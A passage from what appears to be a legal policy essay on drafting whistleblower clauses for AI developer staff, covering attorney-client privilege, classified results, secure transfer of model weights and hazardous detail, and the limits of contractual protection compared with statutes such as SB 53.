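Suppose the company's lawyers interview the researcher about the pathogen test. She may report what the model did, but not what the lawyers said about the company's liability. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), holding that privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts.

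Tests that lawyers commission are harder to deal with because a company may claim that the whole log is privileged, and a court might agree about parts of it. The limit's second sentence stops the company from using that claim against the researcher. Some developers will resist that sentence because they fear losing the privilege in other lawsuits, a risk they could reduce by keeping legal analysis out of test logs.

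### Classified material

If the researcher tests models for the military, some of her results may be classified. Her employer can't give her permission to disclose them, because the decision belongs to the government and an unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. The clause can only direct her to the right place:

"I will report government-classified information only through channels the law provides, such as an inspector general cleared to receive it."

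This is close to savings language, but here the company has no power to promise more. The example at least gives her somewhere to start. The limit applies only to what a government has classified, so the company can't extend it by stamping "secret" on its own files. If she doesn't know whether a result is classified, she can ask the inspector general's office how to send it securely before she describes it.

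### Model weights and hazardous detail

Ordinary email isn't safe enough for some files. A thief who intercepted a model's weights could remove its safeguards, for example. The clause therefore needs a third limit:

"I will send model weights, working exploit code and instructions for making weapons only by a secure method that the recipient accepts."

Only the recipient has to accept the transfer method, because asking the company would reveal the report and bring back the notice duty. If the recipient has no secure way to receive the file, the researcher can describe it and let the recipient request it from the company. She may well have to do this with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, which have no known channel for insiders.

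Some developers will want to forbid staff from sending weights at all. This is reasonable for most reports, since an evaluator can confirm the pathogen result by prompting the model. A total ban is riskier when the report goes to the SEC. If a company had raised money by passing off another developer's model as its own, the weights would be evidence of fraud, and a ban on sending them might violate Rule 21F-17(a). No known SEC order deals with such a ban. A developer that insists on one should at least let the employee tell the SEC what the files are and where the company keeps them.

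### What the clause cannot promise

A company can give up only its own claims. If it permits the researcher to send a test log to the UK AI Security Institute, it would have little basis to sue her for doing so, because trade secret law generally forbids disclosure only when the owner hasn't consented. But the log may also contain the secrets of a customer or partner that hasn't consented. A contract also can't extend the federal trade secret immunity to reports to foreign officials, or suspend the export controls that may apply to some technical details about weapons.

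The promise not to penalise the researcher is also weaker than a statute. If the company fires her, she can sue for breach of contract, but she may have to prove that it fired her for reporting, whereas SB 53 puts most of that burden on the company.

If her visa depends on her job, she could have to leave the country before a judge decides whether the company broke its promise. Gitau and colleagues point out that even the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would leave immigration status unprotected.
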